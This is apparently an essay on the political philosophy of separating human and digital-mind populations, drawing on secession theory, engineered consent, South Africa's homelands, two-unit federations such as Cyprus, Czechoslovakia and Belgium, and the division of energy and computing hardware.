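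Requiring that the remaining state still function creates a different difficulty. If digital workers did most of the skilled work and paid most of the taxes, a human state might be unable to run its hospitals without them. Their right to leave would then weaken as humans came to rely on them more, which seems backwards. Wellman discusses a similar problem with rich regions that want to leave poor ones. He compares such a region to a wealthy spouse, who may divorce but may have to keep supporting the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that courts can enforce payments after a divorce, while no comparable body can make an independent state keep paying its former partner.

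A constitutional right to secede could change politics before anyone used it. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that minorities would threaten to leave to get their way, which would give them something close to a veto over majority decisions. Buchanan answers that a constitution can make secession difficult by requiring large majorities and a waiting period, as Ethiopia's does. These obstacles would work less well with digital populations. A faction that can copy itself can produce a large majority, and a waiting period that suited humans could feel like millennia to the fastest digital minds.

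### Whether copies are a people

Under national theories, the right of self-determination belongs to peoples, not to whoever forms a local majority. In 1990, Avishai Margalit and Joseph Raz defended this right for groups whose common culture shapes most of their members' lives, and whose members mostly grow up in the group instead of qualifying to join. David Miller says more cautiously that nationhood gives a group a "strong claim" to its own state, though other considerations may outweigh that claim.

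A billion copies of one mind would share more memories and values than the members of any nation do, but this would not give them a culture of their own. If the original was an emulation of a woman from Porto, her copies would be culturally Portuguese. Under a national theory, they would belong with other Portuguese people, not with an AI trained from scratch in Shenzhen. "Digital" describes what a mind runs on. Shulman and Bostrom expect digital minds to vary widely, so these minds might have less in common with each other than with the humans around them.

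The philosopher Margaret Moore has a more political idea of a people. Its members must share a political identity, have a history of cooperation, be willing and able to govern a territory, and occupy that territory justly. Digital minds could quickly build a shared history by working together. At a thousand times human speed, they could accumulate a century of shared experience in about five weeks. Just occupation would be harder to show while humans owned the buildings and the land under them.

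Miller also argues that people are willing to redistribute wealth mainly to those they see as fellow nationals. If so, a digital majority might stop paying for humans' basic income. Separation would not secure that income either, because it would end the common budget, and humans who had lived on it would need another source.

Humans might also have a claim to leave. Some philosophers think that a permanent minority, one that will keep losing on the questions it cares about most, may have a right to secede, because it lacks the hope of winning later votes that losers in a democracy usually have. Humans heavily outnumbered by digital voters would fit this description well. But nobody has worked out the theory in detail, and it doesn't support secession by a minority whose aims are unjust, such as American slaveholders or humans who objected that a digital majority had stopped them from owning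 conscious workers.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the right theory of secession depends on how dangerous the split would be. A majority's wish may be enough if the split is likely to be peaceful, as Norway's was, but only an escape from grave injustice could justify one that might start a war, as Croatia's departure from Yugoslavia did. No state has divided between humans and digital minds, so anyone applying this standard would have to guess how dangerous such a split would be.

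### When humans require them to leave

These theories concern a group's right to leave, and none of them gives a majority the right to expel a minority. Wellman's comes closest, because if humans were a majority everywhere except in a few districts full of data centres, they could vote to secede and leave the digital minds in those districts with the rest of the old state. His conditions would give those minds some protection, since the humans could secede only if the remaining state could still function. The vote would also move a border without basing citizenship on whether someone is human or digital, so a digital citizen living on the human side would still be a citizen there.

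A government determined to separate the populations completely would then have to move such people. The legal philosopher Matthew Lister argues that some leading theories of secession would make forced population transfers almost inevitable in practice, although the theorists don't support such transfers. Moving a digital mind is technically simple, since an operator can copy it to a machine across the border and delete the version at home. Bostrom and Shulman think a mind can survive such a transfer, and that it need not be wrong if the mind consents. Without consent, the transfer is deportation, and a government could deport a million minds overnight without the trains or camps that people could photograph as evidence.

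### When the maker designed the wish to leave

Human governments might prefer to avoid having to expel digital minds. They could pay developers to build minds that long to live on the Moon, then hold a referendum in which 99% of digital voters choose to go.

Bradley and Saad examine consent of this sort through an imagined company that builds an emulation called Emma from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. The company tests her in simulated situations, erases her memory of them, and adjusts her mind until she behaves as it wants. If she then agrees to all this, her agreement cannot have authorised the process that produced it, since the process came first. Her agreement is also uninformed, because the tests work only if the company deceives her. And because the company keeps altering her, her consent at one stage is poor evidence that she would consent at the next. Bradley and Saad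 also want stronger evidence of consent when a procedure mainly benefits someone else, as when a person offers a kidney to a stranger.

The philosopher Steve Petersen has defended designed preferences, arguing that it would be permissible to create artificial persons who wanted above all to serve us. Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza are less comfortable with this. They imagine Sun Probe, a conscious spacecraft built to take ecstatic pleasure in diving into the Sun for science, and argue that if its mission were trivial, its makers would have wronged it by giving it too little self-respect. They also think a created person should have the chance to reflect on its values and change them.

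Bostrom and Shulman take an intermediate position. They hold that giving an AI particular motives is not wrong in general, but that informed consent is an unreliable safeguard when someone has engineered the consent, or when one unusually compliant mind can copy itself into a huge exploited class. Both problems could occur together in a referendum on separation if a mind designed to want to leave made a million copies of itself and each copy voted.

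A preference still matters to the mind that has it, even if the preference was designed. A mind designed to love the Moon will probably be happier there than in Lisbon, and it would be cruel to keep it in Lisbon because its preference was designed. But an exile can be content even when the banishment was unjust, so the mind's happiness on the Moon doesn't show that humans were entitled to remove it from their electorate.

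Earlier saved versions of a mind could provide better evidence of consent. Bostrom and Shulman suggest letting such versions approve or veto later changes after seeing their effects. A version from before the lunar training could then say whether it endorsed the result, although someone designed that version too. The evidence would also be stronger if minds from many developers, including developers that gained nothing from the move, wanted to leave, and if those who left could return. The same checks should apply to minds that want to stay, because an employer that would lose its workforce to a digital state has a strong incentive to build workers who find the idea of emigrating unbearable.

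### What humans owe to minds they made

Digital minds might well exist because humans wanted work done. Political theorists have considered what such a history implies in the case of animals. *Zoopolis* (2011), by Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka, sorts animals by their relation to human society. It treats wild animals as sovereign communities whose territory humans should leave alone, and domesticated animals as citizens of a society they share with humans. Animals such as rats and crows, which live among humans without joining their society, are denizens in this scheme, with a right to live there safely but no part in governing.

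In *Political Animals*, Donaldson and Kymlicka base what humans owe animals more on history than on intelligence. They argue that humans confined domesticated animals, bred them to serve human purposes and closed off their other ways of living, and so owe them full membership of the resulting society. The animals may leave if they can do so safely, but most cannot at present, because little unsettled land remains and they have lost the traditions that once let them survive without humans. On this view, humans owe rats less because humans did not breed them to need help.

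By this reasoning, most digital minds would be closer to dairy cows than to wolves, because companies would have made them for their own purposes and they would depend on electricity and hardware that humans supplied. Humans would owe them membership first. Digital minds could choose to separate once they could support themselves, but humans would not be entitled to make that choice for them when they were first switched on.

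The scheme doesn't help with swamping, though, because cows don't vote, so making them citizens doesn't dilute human votes. Donaldson and Kymlicka picture animal citizenship mostly on the scale of a farm sanctuary, where humans watch how the residents use the place and respond, perhaps by digging a larger pond.

The citizenship theorist Rainer Bauböck, in *Can Human and Non-human Animals be Political Equals?*, accepts much of this but denies that moral equals must be political equals. He argues that holding office and deliberating about national policy take abilities that humans can learn and animals cannot. He sees the same limit in international relations. States are equals partly because they write international law together, whereas a treaty to protect wolves would still be a treaty among human states.

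That objection does not apply to digital minds that can argue, vote and negotiate. Risse (2023), in *Moral Status and Political Membership*, asks whether politics requires some capacity beyond intelligence and self-consciousness. Even if it does, a faithful emulation of a citizen would have that capacity too. A digital polity could also sign treaties and keep or break them, so, unlike a wolf pack, it would have a claim to help write international law.

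Bauböck's remarks about humans apply more directly. He finds denizenship a promising status for rats but problematic for people unless it leads to citizenship, as critics of guest-worker schemes have long argued. He also allows that an indigenous people may be justified in renouncing citizenship of the larger state, but says it would be "a terrible injustice" for the state to withhold that citizenship or take it away. The people end up without the larger state's citizenship in both cases, but only in the first is it their own decision.

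Basing political equality on ability could also disadvantage humans. If digital minds debated at their own speed, humans might be unable to follow a parliamentary session, and a digital majority could cite Bauböck to justify protecting humans without giving them a vote.

### The South African homelands

South Africa is the hardest precedent for imposed separation. Its government tried to keep control of the country by turning most of its inhabitants into foreigners. A 1959 law sorted Black people into ethnic groups, each with its own "homeland". South African History Online's *black homeland citizenship act 1970* puts the ten homelands' share of the country's land at about 13%. The 1970 act made every Black South African a citizen of one of the homelands based on birth, residence or cultural ties. They also remained South African nationals for the time being.

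Black South Africans assigned to a homeland lost their South African nationality when it became independent. South Africa declared Transkei independent in October 1976, Bophuthatswana in December 1977, Venda in September 1979 and Ciskei in December 1981. Dugard (1980) estimated in *South Africa's "Independent" Homelands* that the first three declarations had stripped about seven million people of their nationality. Transkei's statute covered anyone without another homeland who spoke one of the territory's languages, or who was "culturally or otherwise associated" with people who did. Many of its new citizens had never lived in the territory. In 1978 the responsible minister, C.P. Mulder, told Parliament that when the policy was complete "there will be not one black man with South African citizenship", and that Parliament would no longer have a moral obligation to accommodate Black people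 politically.

Black workers went on living in South African cities, but they were now foreigners. The independence statutes preserved their existing rights apart from citizenship, but under a 1978 amendment their children born after independence had only a foreigner's claim to live there. The government could also deport people it disliked, and in August 1978 it sent a trade unionist, Pindile Mfeti, to Transkei "in the public interest". British immigrants could apply for naturalisation, but these new foreigners could not, because the law admitted only people likely to assimilate with the country's European inhabitants.

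Other governments refused to recognise Transkei. *Nonrecognition of the Independence of Transkei* (1978) notes that South Africa was the only state to send diplomats to the independence celebrations. The United Nations General Assembly and Security Council both condemned Transkei's independence and called on states not to recognise it. Dugard thought that recognition might have been possible if South Africa had not forced Transkeian nationality on everyone with a connection to the territory. Evans (2025), in *Apartheid and the Bantustans*, also warns against treating Transkei's failure to win recognition as inevitable, since British and American leaders declined for years to rule it out.

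The homelands could not support themselves. Evans describes scattered, crowded rural territories with little industry, which depended on wages that migrants sent home and on money from the South African government. In 1991, The Christian Science Monitor reported that only Bophuthatswana could generate wealth, from platinum and vanadium. South Africa reincorporated all the homelands in 1994, when apartheid ended.

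The comparison with digital minds is imperfect. Black South Africans had lived in the country long before the state existed, and they were claiming an ordinary share in its government. White voters faced an existing majority, whereas a digital population could double in a day. But a human government would be copying the South African method if it kept digital workers in its offices and factories while registering them as citizens of a server farm they had never run on. It would have a better reason to worry about numbers, but the citizenship it assigned would be no more real than the South African version.

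### A test of legitimate separation

The South African case suggests that a legitimate separation must give the new polity a viable territory. For digital minds, this means enough energy and hardware to run on, and the ability to repair both. If the human government can cut off the power, the digital polity is no more independent than Transkei was. The new polity should also receive a fair share of the assets that the two populations built together, unlike in South Africa, where the government kept about 87% of the land.

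Consent has to be real and has to come from individuals. In 1980 the Quail Commission advised Ciskei to accept independence only if Ciskeians living elsewhere could choose Ciskeian status, South African status or both. An individual choice of this kind suits digital minds much better than a referendum, because a faction can win a referendum by copying itself but cannot choose a status for anyone else.

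Finally, those who stay must not lose rights, including the vote if they had it. South Africa preserved a few rights of existing residents but permanently denied them the vote. This condition must also protect people from less obvious losses, such as a new power to deport them or a lesser status for their children.

Separation could meet all four conditions if digital minds asked to leave or if the two sides agreed to separate, provided that individuals could decline to go. Expulsion would not, because it lacks consent. Singapore shows that an expelled population can do well if it has a viable territory and its own government, which makes an expulsion less regrettable but does not justify it.

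Under this test, separation might do little to prevent swamping, because most digital citizens might stay in the human electorate if allowed to. A human government could let existing digital citizens stay while giving any new copies citizenship only in the digital polity. This looks uncomfortably like the 1978 amendment, which exempted parents but made their children foreigners. The rule would be easier to defend if the original knew about it before making the copy, and if the copy could actually live in the digital polity. Even then, existing digital citizens would keep their votes, so humans who wanted separation to protect them would need to arrange it before they enfranchised a digital majority.

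### Full citizenship elsewhere or a fraction of a vote here

Defenders of separation can reply that a shared state would be worse. If each digital vote counted for a hundredth of a human one, every digital citizen would be an inferior member of the only state they had. In their own polity, they could have a full vote, stand for any office and live under laws written for minds like theirs.

South Africa's government made much the same claim about the homelands, and it was false. Unelected chiefs held 75 of the 150 seats in Transkei's assembly, and its government depended on Pretoria for money. A digital polity with its own power stations and an elected parliament could make the claim true. The reply seems right for minds that live there or want to, since they would have a full vote in a real state instead of a hundredth of a vote.

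The case for imposing separation is much weaker when a digital mind lives and works in Lisbon. If votes were weighted to give each population half the power, digital citizens would at least share control of the laws they lived under. Separation would give the mind in Lisbon a full vote in a distant state but no say over the police, courts and employers it dealt with every day.

Dual nationality would close some of that gap. Dugard thought that South Africa would have avoided much of the hostility if it had let Transkeians keep their South African nationality, but this would have defeated the government's aim of having no Black nationals. By 1980 Prime Minister P.W. Botha was talking of a "constellation" of southern African states, perhaps with a shared confederal nationality. Dugard believed that Black South Africans might accept such a link while the country worked out something better,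 as long as it did not permanently exclude them from South African politics.

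## Confederation, two-unit federation and full partition

A confederal link of the kind Botha floated could mean only a shared passport, or a council with real power over both populations. Existing federations suggest what such a council might handle. Watts found in *Comparing Federal Systems* (2008) that central governments generally run defence, foreign relations and the currency, even out wealth between regions, and lead in managing the economy. Member units usually keep education, health and natural resources.

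Human and digital polities could manage with a shorter list, but three matters would be hard to leave off it. They would need some understanding about security, because either side could attack the other. They would also compete for energy. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar point out that artificial persons would need electricity and computing power instead of food and shelter, but would still draw on the same resources as humans. The two polities would also need rules on making new minds, which no federal constitution has had to cover.

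| | Two-unit federation | Confederation | Partition with a treaty | Full partition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the common body decides | Laws that bind citizens directly | Matters the two governments lend it | Nothing new, since the treaty fixes the terms | There is no common body |
| How it votes | By head count, or by a majority within each population | One vote for each government | Both governments must sign any change | No votes |
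| Who can block | The larger population, or either one if both must agree | Either government | Either government | Neither can stop the other |
| How a member leaves | Usually only with the other's consent | By the procedure in its charter | By giving notice | Both have already left |
| Security | One army | Separate forces that act together by agreement | Promises not to attack, perhaps with inspections | Each arms as it likes |
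| Energy | One law for the whole grid | Agreed shares, which each government enforces at home | Fixed terms of sale | Each uses what it controls |
| New minds | A central law that binds every developer | An agreed limit, which each government enforces at home | A limit written into the treaty | Each decides for itself |

If new digital minds were limited to 100 million a year, federal inspectors could enter data centres in either polity and count the minds there. A confederal council would have to rely on the digital government to count its own citizens and punish those who copied themselves too often. INSS's *Resolving the Israeli–Palestinian Conflict* (2021), from an Israeli security institute, describes a similar choice for a confederation of two states. The common body could have its own executive and courts working directly inside both states, or it could be a forum of representatives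 whose decisions each state's own officials carry out. With a forum, humans would have no inspectors of their own to check compliance with the limit. Giving the common body its own officials would in effect make the arrangement a federation.

The value of these arrangements depends partly on their exit rules. Most federal constitutions prohibit a unit from leaving on its own, and Watts notes that central governments have usually been willing to fight to prevent it. Members of a confederation can normally leave, so a human veto over digital copying would last only as long as the digital polity preferred obeying it to leaving. Prohibiting exit would help only if someone could enforce the prohibition, and a human army might not be able to.

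### Counting polities instead of heads

If 10 million humans and 1 billion digital minds elect an assembly by head count, humans choose about 1% of its members. If the digital population grows to 100 billion, the human share falls to 0.01%. In a council where each polity's delegation has half the votes, population growth doesn't change the human share. Neither delegation has a majority alone, so each can block the other.

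Constitution-writers can also combine the two ways of counting. *Political confederation*, a 1999 article in the American Political Science Review, models a union in which some of the voting weight follows population and the rest is divided equally among the member states. Voters in the model don't know exactly what policies the union will adopt, and they can reduce that risk by giving the states more weight. If a share *w* of the votes is divided equally between a human and a digital polity and the rest follows population, humans hold *w*/2 + (1 − *w*) × 0.0099 of the total, where 0.0099 is their share of the population. To block decisions that need a two-thirds majority, they would need *w* to be at least 66%. At 70%, they could block them however large the digital population became.

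One objection is that a human then counts for as much as a hundred digital minds, which is the inequality that made weighted votes objectionable in a shared state. Nauru and India have equal votes in the United Nations General Assembly, but few people mind because the Assembly cannot tax Indians. Equal votes for unequal populations are easy to defend in a council that handles border incidents and a ceiling on copying, but become harder to defend as the council gains more power over daily life.

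The protection also depends on there being only two members. If the digital polity splits into nine states, and the council gives every state one vote, a single human state has 10% of the votes. With *n* digital states its share is 1/(*n* + 1), so a hundred of them would reduce it to 0.99%, the same as under a head count. Splitting would be easy for a digital polity, which could divide its register of citizens and copy its constitution. The United States did something similar in 1889, when it admitted Dakota Territory as two states, which gave its settlers four senators instead of two.

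Humans could also gain votes by dividing their states, and they would start with far more. Nearly 200 human states already exist, so if each state had one vote, a single digital state would have about half of one per cent of the total. Digital minds would then have a strong reason to divide their own state, and they could do so faster than humans.

A charter can prevent this race by naming the two populations and giving them a mutual veto, so that decisions need the consent of both, however many states each contains. If each side has several states, a decision could require a majority of the human states and a majority of the digital ones. Requiring every state to agree would protect humans equally well, but it would also give each of the nine digital states its own veto. Either way, someone has to decide which side a mixed state belongs to, such as a city where uploads live with their human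 families.

Having more states also has advantages. Watts observes that federations with many units can settle disputes through shifting alliances, and that Switzerland has stayed calm partly because its divisions of language, religion and wealth cut across one another. A human state that sells electricity and a digital state that buys it might vote together against a rival pair. Shifting alliances help only if the states' interests often cross the line between human and digital. Watts considers three members hardly better than two, because one almost always comes to believe the other two have allied against it. A single human state in a federation with two digital ones would probably believe this from the start.

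### Who gains from a deadlock

When each side has a veto and they cannot agree, the existing rule stays in force. The side that grows or acts faster under that rule gains from the delay and has little reason to compromise.

Suppose the two polities, each with a veto on a shared council, have limited the digital population to 1 billion for five years. If the limit expires unless both renew it, the digital delegation can end it by refusing to renew. A population that then doubled every year would reach 32 billion after five years of fruitless talks. If the limit instead stays until both agree to lift it, the human delegation can keep it by refusing to discuss the matter, and digital citizens must wait for human permission to reproduce.

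Deadlock over energy also favours one side, and the rule already in force determines which. If each polity may use whatever it builds, stalled negotiations benefit the one that builds faster. If a treaty gives each side half, a stalemate preserves the human half, even after the digital population has grown a hundredfold and could make much greater use of the power. On security, a joint force that moves only when both governments agree is useless in a dispute between them, so deadlock favours the side with the stronger forces of its own.

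A month's adjournment would also feel like a lifetime to fast-running digital officials. They would still have to wait for physical processes such as concrete setting, but they could have every contract, design and legal argument ready before the humans came back.

Humans therefore need a favourable default as well as a veto. The default should not be too favourable, though, because a digital polity held for decades to a population limit it regards as obsolete will try to leave. A formula might help by changing the limit without a vote, for example by raising it as new power stations open. INSS expects that two states of equal status may need a third party to break stalemates, which would give an outsider some power over both.

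### Two-unit unions among humans

Political scientists call two-unit unions dyadic. A standard starting point is "Dyadic Federations and Confederations" (1988) by Ivo Duchacek, a Czech-born political scientist whose native Czechoslovakia, itself a two-unit federation, broke up less than five years later. Watts, who cites the article, argues that with only two units, neither can look for a new ally, and that insistence on parity in everything produces repeated impasses. The less populous unit keeps demanding equal influence because it fears the other's numbers, and the larger one comes to resent the constraints. Watts expects a two-unit confederation to do even worse than a two-unit federation, because each member of a confederation normally has a veto on all major decisions.

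When the Republic of Cyprus was founded in 1960, Greek and Turkish Cypriots lived in many of the same towns, so the constitution assigned institutions to people instead of territories, much as the personality principle would. Each community had its own chamber for religion, education and culture. Under the *Cyprus Constitution*, voters elected the President and Vice-President separately but on the same day, and land reform could redistribute land only within the former owner's community.

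Greek Cypriots held 35 seats in the House of Representatives and Turkish Cypriots held 15, although a split based on population would have been 40 to 10, according to Country Studies' *1960 Constitution*. Ordinary bills needed a simple majority. Taxes, changes to the electoral law and laws on the separate town councils needed a majority of each community's members, so if everyone attended, eight Turkish Cypriot members could block a tax. The cabinet had seven Greek and three Turkish ministers and decided by majority, but the President or the Vice-President had a final veto over its decisions, according to the Turkish Coalition of America, which reproduces parts of the constitution. The veto covered foreign affairs, defence and security.

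Disagreement over town councils caused much of the deadlock. The constitution required separate Greek and Turkish municipalities in the five main towns, but Greek Cypriot leaders didn't want them, and the two sides could not agree on a law. Turkish Cypriot members used their separate majority to hold up taxes in 1961, partly to press the government on this and on their promised share of civil service jobs. The temporary law on municipalities expired at the end of 1962. In November 1963 President Makarios proposed thirteen amendments, which would have abolished the vetoes and the separate majorities. Fighting began in December, and Turkish Cypriots stopped taking part in the government.

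Greek Cypriots then ran the republic alone. In 1964 its courts accepted this as a necessity, and most other governments continued to recognise the republic. The larger community lost less from the breakdown because it could operate the state without its partner. A digital polity that ran the power stations and payment systems would likewise lose less if a joint government collapsed.

Malaysia did not give its two main rivals a mutual veto. When Singapore joined in 1963, the dispute was largely about the new country's ethnic balance. Malaya and Singapore together would have had more Chinese than Malays, and the Malayan government wanted to include Sabah and Sarawak, in Borneo, partly to offset this. Although Malaysia had many member states, Watts treats its conflict with Singapore as bipolar.

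Singapore had roughly a sixth of the people in the new federation of Malaysia and received 15 of the 159 seats in the federal parliament, about 9%. In return it kept control of education and labour policy. Its citizens could vote only in Singapore, but its parties could run candidates elsewhere. In 1964 its ruling party ran candidates on the mainland and won one seat. Its leaders then campaigned for a "Malaysian Malaysia", in which Malays would have no special position. Malay politicians saw this as an attempt to take over the federal government. Race riots and arguments about revenue and a common market worsened the conflict.

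The federal government in Kuala Lumpur and Singapore's government could not agree on who the federation was for, although parliament could still settle most questions by simple majority. In August 1965 the federal parliament removed Singapore without a single vote against. If humans let digital minds into a shared state but give them too few votes, parties with digital leaders and human candidates might seek power anyway, the kind of influence that alarmed the federal government.

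Czechoslovakia came closest to the council of two delegations. According to Aspen Institute Central Europe's *Federalization*, relations between Czechs and Slovaks had been difficult since the country's foundation in 1918, and its later conversion from a centralised state into a federation shaped much of what followed. Under the federal system that began in 1969, one chamber of parliament represented the population, and the other had 75 Czech and 75 Slovak deputies. Important laws needed a majority of each group's deputies in that second chamber, and constitutional changes needed three-fifths of each. Thirty-one deputies from either group could therefore block a constitutional amendment, although Slovaks were only a third of the population.

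For twenty years this hardly mattered, because the Communist Party made the decisions. Once the party lost power at the end of 1989, the vetoes began to matter, and early in 1990 parliament spent weeks arguing over whether the country's name should have a hyphen. The 1992 elections brought Václav Klaus to power in the Czech lands and Vladimír Mečiar in Slovakia. Klaus wanted rapid market reform under a strong federal government, while Mečiar wanted a much looser union. That July, Slovak deputies blocked the re-election of Václav Havel as federal president, and the federation dissolved peacefully at the end of the year. Watts blames the breakup on parties that competed in only one half of the country and benefited from conflict with the other half.

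The state union of Serbia and Montenegro, created in 2003, failed mostly because Montenegrin leaders did not want it. Montenegro had about 8% of the population but 35 of the assembly's 126 seats. Under the Government of Serbia's *Constitutional Charter of the State Union of Serbia and Montenegro*, a decision needed a majority of all deputies and a majority of the deputies from each state, so 18 Montenegrin deputies could block any decision. The presidents of the union and of the two states controlled the army by consensus. Each state sent an equal number of judges to the common court. Citizens of one state had the same rights in the other as its own citizens, except the right to vote. This arrangement is close to what Caviola proposes for digital minds in human territory.

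The State Union of Serbia and Montenegro had almost no power. Keil (2020), in *Imposed Unions and Imperfect States*, describes it as the creation of Javier Solana, the European Union's foreign policy chief, when Montenegrin leaders already wanted independence. It depended on the two states for money and never passed a citizenship law. Montenegro ran its own foreign policy, and Keil argues that it wrote its citizenship law to exclude resident Serbs, who were likely to vote against independence. A digital polity planning to leave a union could shape its electorate much more easily by copying members who favored leaving.

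The charter allowed either state to hold a referendum on leaving after three years. Montenegro held one in May 2006, and 55.5% voted to leave, just above the 55% the European Union required. Keil contrasts this with Bosnia, where outside powers also imposed a union in 1995 but gave its parts no right to leave. Bosnia has survived but remains deadlocked, and for much of its history an international official with the power to impose laws and dismiss politicians has kept it running.

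### Why Belgium has lasted

Belgium formally has six federal units (three Communities and three Regions), but its politics is mostly a contest between Dutch and French speakers. Watts puts the Flemish Community at 59.7% of the population. Ordinary laws need only a parliamentary majority, but laws that change the balance between the communities need two-thirds of all votes and a majority in each language group. Apart from the prime minister, the cabinet must contain equal numbers of Dutch and French speakers. Three-quarters of a language group can also suspend a bill that they think would seriously harm relations between the communities, which gives the cabinet thirty days to propose a solution.

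The deadlocks have mostly concerned powers, money and the status of Brussels and its suburbs. After the election of June 2010, parties took 541 days to form a government. They eventually agreed to move more powers and money from the centre to the Communities and Regions, as they had several times before. During those 541 days, the Communities and Regions went on running schools and roads, and a caretaker government handled the rest. Each settlement has reduced both what the parties can fight over and what a federal government has to do.

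Reuchamps's *What's holding Belgium together?* lists the usual answers, including the national football team, beer or chocolate, the king, the public debt and Brussels. The debt and Brussels probably matter most, because they would be so hard to divide. Brussels lies inside Flanders but most of its residents speak French, so neither side could easily keep it after a split, though both would want to. A power grid or chip factory that both humans and digital minds needed might hold them together in a similar way, at least until one population built its own.

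Other federations have shared the conditions that helped Belgium. *When Have Dyadic Federations Succeeded and When Have They Failed?* (Niessen, Reuchamps and colleagues, 2020) compared all democratic two-community federations, past and present, to find which combinations of conditions went with survival. Federations tended to survive when their populations were spread across the territory and they had proportional elections or national parties, or when the communities shared executive power and wealth fairly evenly. Federations were likely to fail when they had neither proportional elections nor national parties and their communities were unequal in wealth and easy to separate on a map. Those that failed did so early, and the others usually lasted for many years.

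A union between an Earth reserved for humans and a digital polity in space would do badly on these measures, because the two populations would be completely separable and, before long, very unequal in wealth. Mixing them in the same cities would improve the union's chances, but it would also bring back the problem that separation was supposed to avoid, which is resident workers without a vote. Proportional elections and parties with both human and digital members might help a federation, but a confederation could not use them because it has no common electorate.

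The record may still exaggerate the danger of having only two units. There are few cases, and Watts warns that countries often become federations because they are already hard to govern, so some of these unions might have failed under any constitution. But allotting seats by population also has a bad precedent. Pakistan's 1956 constitution gave its two wings equal representation, although the east had more people. When the military government allotted seats by population for the 1970 election, an eastern party won a majority. The army and the leading western politician would not accept an eastern government, and in 1971 the country broke apart in a war. Humans who had relied on equal representation might react similarly to losing it.

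### Ending the common institutions

Full partition removes the council and therefore the deadlock. It also removes any human say over how many digital minds the digital state creates, how much energy it uses and how it arms itself. A treaty can keep limits on a few of these, but both governments must agree to change it. As with a deadlocked council, an outdated rule may then stay in force because one side has no reason to replace it.

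Separated states do not reliably keep the links they promise each other. Watts found that economic ties fell far short of expectations even after the relatively amicable splits of Malaysia and Czechoslovakia. The Czech and Slovak governments planned to keep sharing a currency for a time, but the currency union lasted less than six weeks.

The Czech and Slovak republics agreed to divide federal land and buildings by location and most other assets two to one, roughly in line with their populations. When Serbia and Montenegro formed their union, each state received the former federal property on its territory, except what the common institutions needed. Dividing shared assets by population between a billion digital minds and 10 million humans would leave humans with about 1%. Dividing them by location would let humans keep every server and power station on human land, including the machines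 running the digital citizens.

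## Dividing territory, energy and computing hardware

A digital citizen can think only while a server is running it. Today's servers are in data centres on human territory, where human utilities supply the electricity and human technicians replace failed parts. Any settlement would have to specify who gets the servers and the power that runs them.

The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (2026) that data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, 17% more than the year before, and expects them to use about 950 TWh in 2030. The world used 28,600 TWh of electricity in 2025, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate as power systems adjust to recent shocks*, so data centres used about 1.7% of the total. A digital polity that used that share would be a small customer, and its suppliers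 could cut off its power.

Besides electricity, AI servers need cooling, memory chips and power equipment. The IEA expects that by 2027 a single rack of servers the size of a large refrigerator could draw as much power at its peak as 65 households. Such a rack gives off as much heat as 30 gas boilers, so it would have to shut down within minutes if its cooling failed. A shortage of the memory chips that AI processors need will probably last until at least the end of 2027. Some of the power equipment depends on materials from a few producers, notably in China.

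Servers also wear out or become obsolete, and operators typically replace them after about six years, so dividing the hardware once would achieve little. Czech and Slovak negotiators could settle the division of tanks and aircraft with a single two-to-one split, but a digital polity that received half the world's servers in 2040 would have few of them still running in 2050. It would need a lasting right to buy new chips, or factories of its own, which would take a long time to build. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and most of those chips come from Taiwan.

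### Enclaves and ceded land

A digital polity could start by renting a building where its own law applied. Estonia already has something like this for its data. Estonia borders Russia and suffered cyberattacks in 2007, so its government wanted its records to survive even if it lost control of its territory. Under a 2017 agreement, it keeps copies of ten important databases, including the land and population registers, in a "data embassy" in Luxembourg. The premises have protections modelled on those of an ordinary embassy, so Luxembourg's police cannot enter or seize anything without Estonia's permission.

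On similar terms, a digital government could protect its citizens from searches and from local courts that might order their deletion. It could also rent space in twenty countries and keep saved copies of every citizen in several of them, so that losing one site would interrupt lives but not end them. But these legal protections would not guarantee a supply of electricity. Estonia can accept that risk because its data embassy holds only spare records, whereas the servers in a digital enclave would hold the citizens themselves.

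Long leases of land have a mixed record. Britain owned Hong Kong Island and Kowloon outright but held the New Territories, most of the colony's land, on a 99-year lease from 1898. When the lease ran out in 1997, Britain gave back the whole colony, largely because Hong Kong Island and Kowloon could not function without the New Territories. The American naval base at Guantánamo Bay in Cuba has lasted longer. Its lease ends only if both governments agree or the Americans leave, and when Cuba cut off the base's water in 1964, the US Navy built a desalination plant. A digital polity could hold a leased enclave in the same way if it were rich enough to replace whatever the host country withheld.

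If the new state bought its territory outright, it would have no landlord. The area could be modest at first. A solar farm in a sunny desert yields very roughly 10 watts per square metre of site, averaged over day and night. At that rate, about 5,500 square kilometres, slightly less than the area of Brunei, could supply all the electricity that data centres used in 2025. But if the state's demand doubled every year, it would need panels covering all the land on Earth within fifteen years.

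Fusion or fission would take up less land but would still produce heat. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper on how to handle very rapid technological change, calculates that fusion plants producing half as much power as Earth receives from sunlight would warm the planet by around 25°C. Nearly all the electricity a computer uses ends up as heat, which would spread into human territory whoever owned the power station.

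People also live on or claim nearly all the land that anyone would want. If a human state sold a district whose residents had not agreed to move or to live under a digital government, it would be treating them much as South Africa treated the people it assigned to homelands.

### Computers in orbit

Companies have begun moving computers off the planet for commercial reasons. On 25 November 2026 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) approved SpaceX's request to launch up to a million satellites as data centres. The satellites would measure 70 to 75 metres and orbit at an altitude of roughly 500 to 1,000 kilometres (Szondy 2026, *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*). SpaceX has until November 2033 to put the first one in orbit and until November 2040 to complete the constellation (Neenan 2026, *FCC Approves SpaceX to Launch 1 Million Orbital Data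 Centers*).

Google's project is much smaller so far. *Google Launches AI Data Center Prototype Into Orbit on SpaceX Rocket* (Maxwell, 2026) describes a refrigerator-sized satellite with four AI chips that went up on 1 October. Google has since ordered a launch for more satellites on one of Blue Origin's heavy rockets, according to *Google Orders Heavy-Lift Launch for Project Suncatcher from Blue Origin* (Jewett, 2026).

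A digital polity in orbit would generate its own solar power and would not need to rent land. It would still depend on Earth for replacement chips and the rockets to launch them, since satellites in low orbits usually last only a few years. It would also be easy to attack. In 2007 China destroyed one of its own satellites at an altitude of about 865 kilometres, well within the range of altitudes planned for SpaceX's data centres.

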